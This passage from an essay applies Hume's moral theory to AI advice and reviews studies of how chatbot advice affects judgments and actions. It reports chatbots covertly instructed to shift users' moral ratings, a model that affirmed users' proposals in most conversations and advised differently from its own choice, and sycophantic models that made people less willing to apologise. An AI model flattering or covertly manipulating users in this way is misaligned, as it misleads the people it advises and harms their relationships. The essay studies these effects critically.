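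In this respect the three models resemble the colleague more than the clerk. The evidence is limited, because Chen and colleagues tested compliance with stated policies, not approval of a character, and measured preferences among a few fixed actions. A stronger test would suppress whatever state is active when a model praises honest strangers, then check both its verdicts and its conduct. If the model became less ready to praise honesty and also less honest in its own work, one state would be producing both the praise and the conduct, as a calm passion does. It would still be a calm passion only on the functional reading, which does not require anyone to feel it.

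### Reasoning that prepares a sentiment

A verdict that does not move its author may still move the person who hears it. Hume says in the Enquiry (EPM 1.9) that some kinds of beauty please at first sight, but that people often need much reasoning to feel the proper sentiment about a work of art. He thinks moral beauty is largely like the beauty of art in this respect. People may have to draw fine distinctions, make distant comparisons and establish the facts before they can approve or disapprove as they should.

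This remark does not require the same person to do the reasoning and the feeling. A system could supply facts about distant people, and the listener could sympathise with those people.

Suppose an AI tells a man about to buy some cheap shirts that the factory's owner keeps the fire door locked and docked a woman a week's pay for asking for the key. These details, like the story of the headteacher who mocked a boy's stammer, are more likely to arouse a feeling than a bare verdict is. Hume observes at T 3.3.1.13 that particular things affect the imagination more than general ones, and that sentiments are hard to arouse when their objects are "loose and undetermin'd".

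This gives a good deal of influence to whoever selects the particulars. A model that described only the owner's debts and sleepless nights would direct the man's sympathy to the owner. To prepare him for a corrected sentiment, the model would have to describe how the owner's conduct affects everyone who deals with him. The man may disapprove of the owner and still buy the shirts, because his sympathy with the workers has reached only his imagination.

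### What people think of the advice

People often rate moral advice from models highly. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's replies to 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist with those of the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a pilot study, online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy chose the more useful reply to a dilemma without knowing who had written each one. They chose GPT-4's reply 57 per cent of the time.

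In the main study, with 642 people, one group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to consult an AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. A second group read both replies, labelled by source, and chose GPT-4's in 46.8 per cent. A third group read them without the labels and chose GPT-4's in 53.7 per cent. The first two figures are hard to compare because the first group chose an adviser and the second chose the more useful reply. The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference between them shows that the labels made some people less likely to choose GPT-4's reply.

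In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to judging advice by readers' ratings, because a reader who gives a dilemma little thought may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long reflection. Terwiesch adds that it is hard to separate the quality of a model's moral advice from its skill at persuasion. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

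### What people do after hearing it

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

Participants rated the model much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also gave facts about the charity more often. Yet people who talked to it pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. These differences could be due to chance.

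This comes close to testing the proposed division of labour, and the facts did not make people more generous. Hume could say that the beneficiaries were too distant to move people. But the conversations lasted only about four minutes, and nobody had told the model to describe the people the charity helps.

The model's advice also differed from its own choice. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it had adapted to each user's point of view. It affirmed what the user proposed in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

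A chatbot instructed to persuade people can change their moral judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Without telling the participants, the researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. On a nine-point scale, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes lasted at least two weeks.

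Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the possibility that ratings changed only because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle. Such drift could have affected the comparison because the acts that participants did not discuss in moral terms had middling ratings to begin with. The effects on how severely participants would punish the wrongdoers were weaker and inconsistent. The researchers suggest this was because the chatbot had argued only about immorality, but it also fits Hume's view that a judgment can change without a change in the passions.

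Which way a verdict moves a listener may depend on which model gives it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the advice two OpenAI models gave when each was asked 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others from a runaway trolley. GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40.1 per cent of the time.

### Flattery and the other side of a quarrel

Research on people's own quarrels shows the clearest effects on their readiness to act. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most readers of an internet forum had thought them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model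 that the researchers had made either flattering or critical.

Participants who received the flattering advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28 and 21 per cent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

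The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. In Hume's terms, they kept users in their own particular point of view. Since no group received neutral advice, flattery may have made people less willing to make amends, criticism may have made them more willing, or both. If criticism had some effect, a system without feelings can help bring about a sentiment that influences how people act.

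Hume's theory suggests one reason why advice might matter more here than in the malaria experiment. A person who has quarrelled with a sister already cares about her, so a reminder of how the evening looked to her can arouse a lively sympathy, whereas the children a malaria charity protects are strangers. But the studies also differed in other ways. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and letters, not money, and their critical model described the other person's side as well as giving a verdict. To test the effects of verdicts and descriptions separately, an experimenter could give one group only a verdict and another only a description of the people affected, and compare how much each group gave or did for them.

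Listeners do not seem to need an adviser who feels anything. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected their judgments and their willingness to make amends just as much when they thought it came from a machine. *A moral Turing test*, however, found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whatever the real source.

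### Losing the habit

Relying on such advice might weaken people's ability to take up the general point of view themselves. On Hume's account, they learn to do so by experience, as they find that others see a quarrel differently and have to allow for it. Someone who takes every quarrel to a model may get less of this practice. Teng and colleagues similarly worry that people who accept a model's output as good enough gradually hand over to it the work of forming their beliefs.

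One reply is that the loss depends on what the adviser does. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that such systems should help users examine a dilemma and question their assumptions instead of acting as moral authorities. Before offering any opinion, a model could ask a man how his brother would describe their argument and who else it had upset. In answering, he would practise correcting his own sentiments, much as he might with a tactful friend.

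The reply shows that advice need not weaken the habit, but people may not choose the advice that strengthens it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use the flattering model again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Companies that train models to please users therefore have little reason to make those models ask awkward questions.

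None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the habit weakens. Researchers could give one group a model that delivers verdicts and another group a model that responds only with questions. After a year of use, everyone would judge new quarrels without help, hearing only one party's account of each. If the objection is right, the group that received verdicts would side more often with the person whose account they heard.
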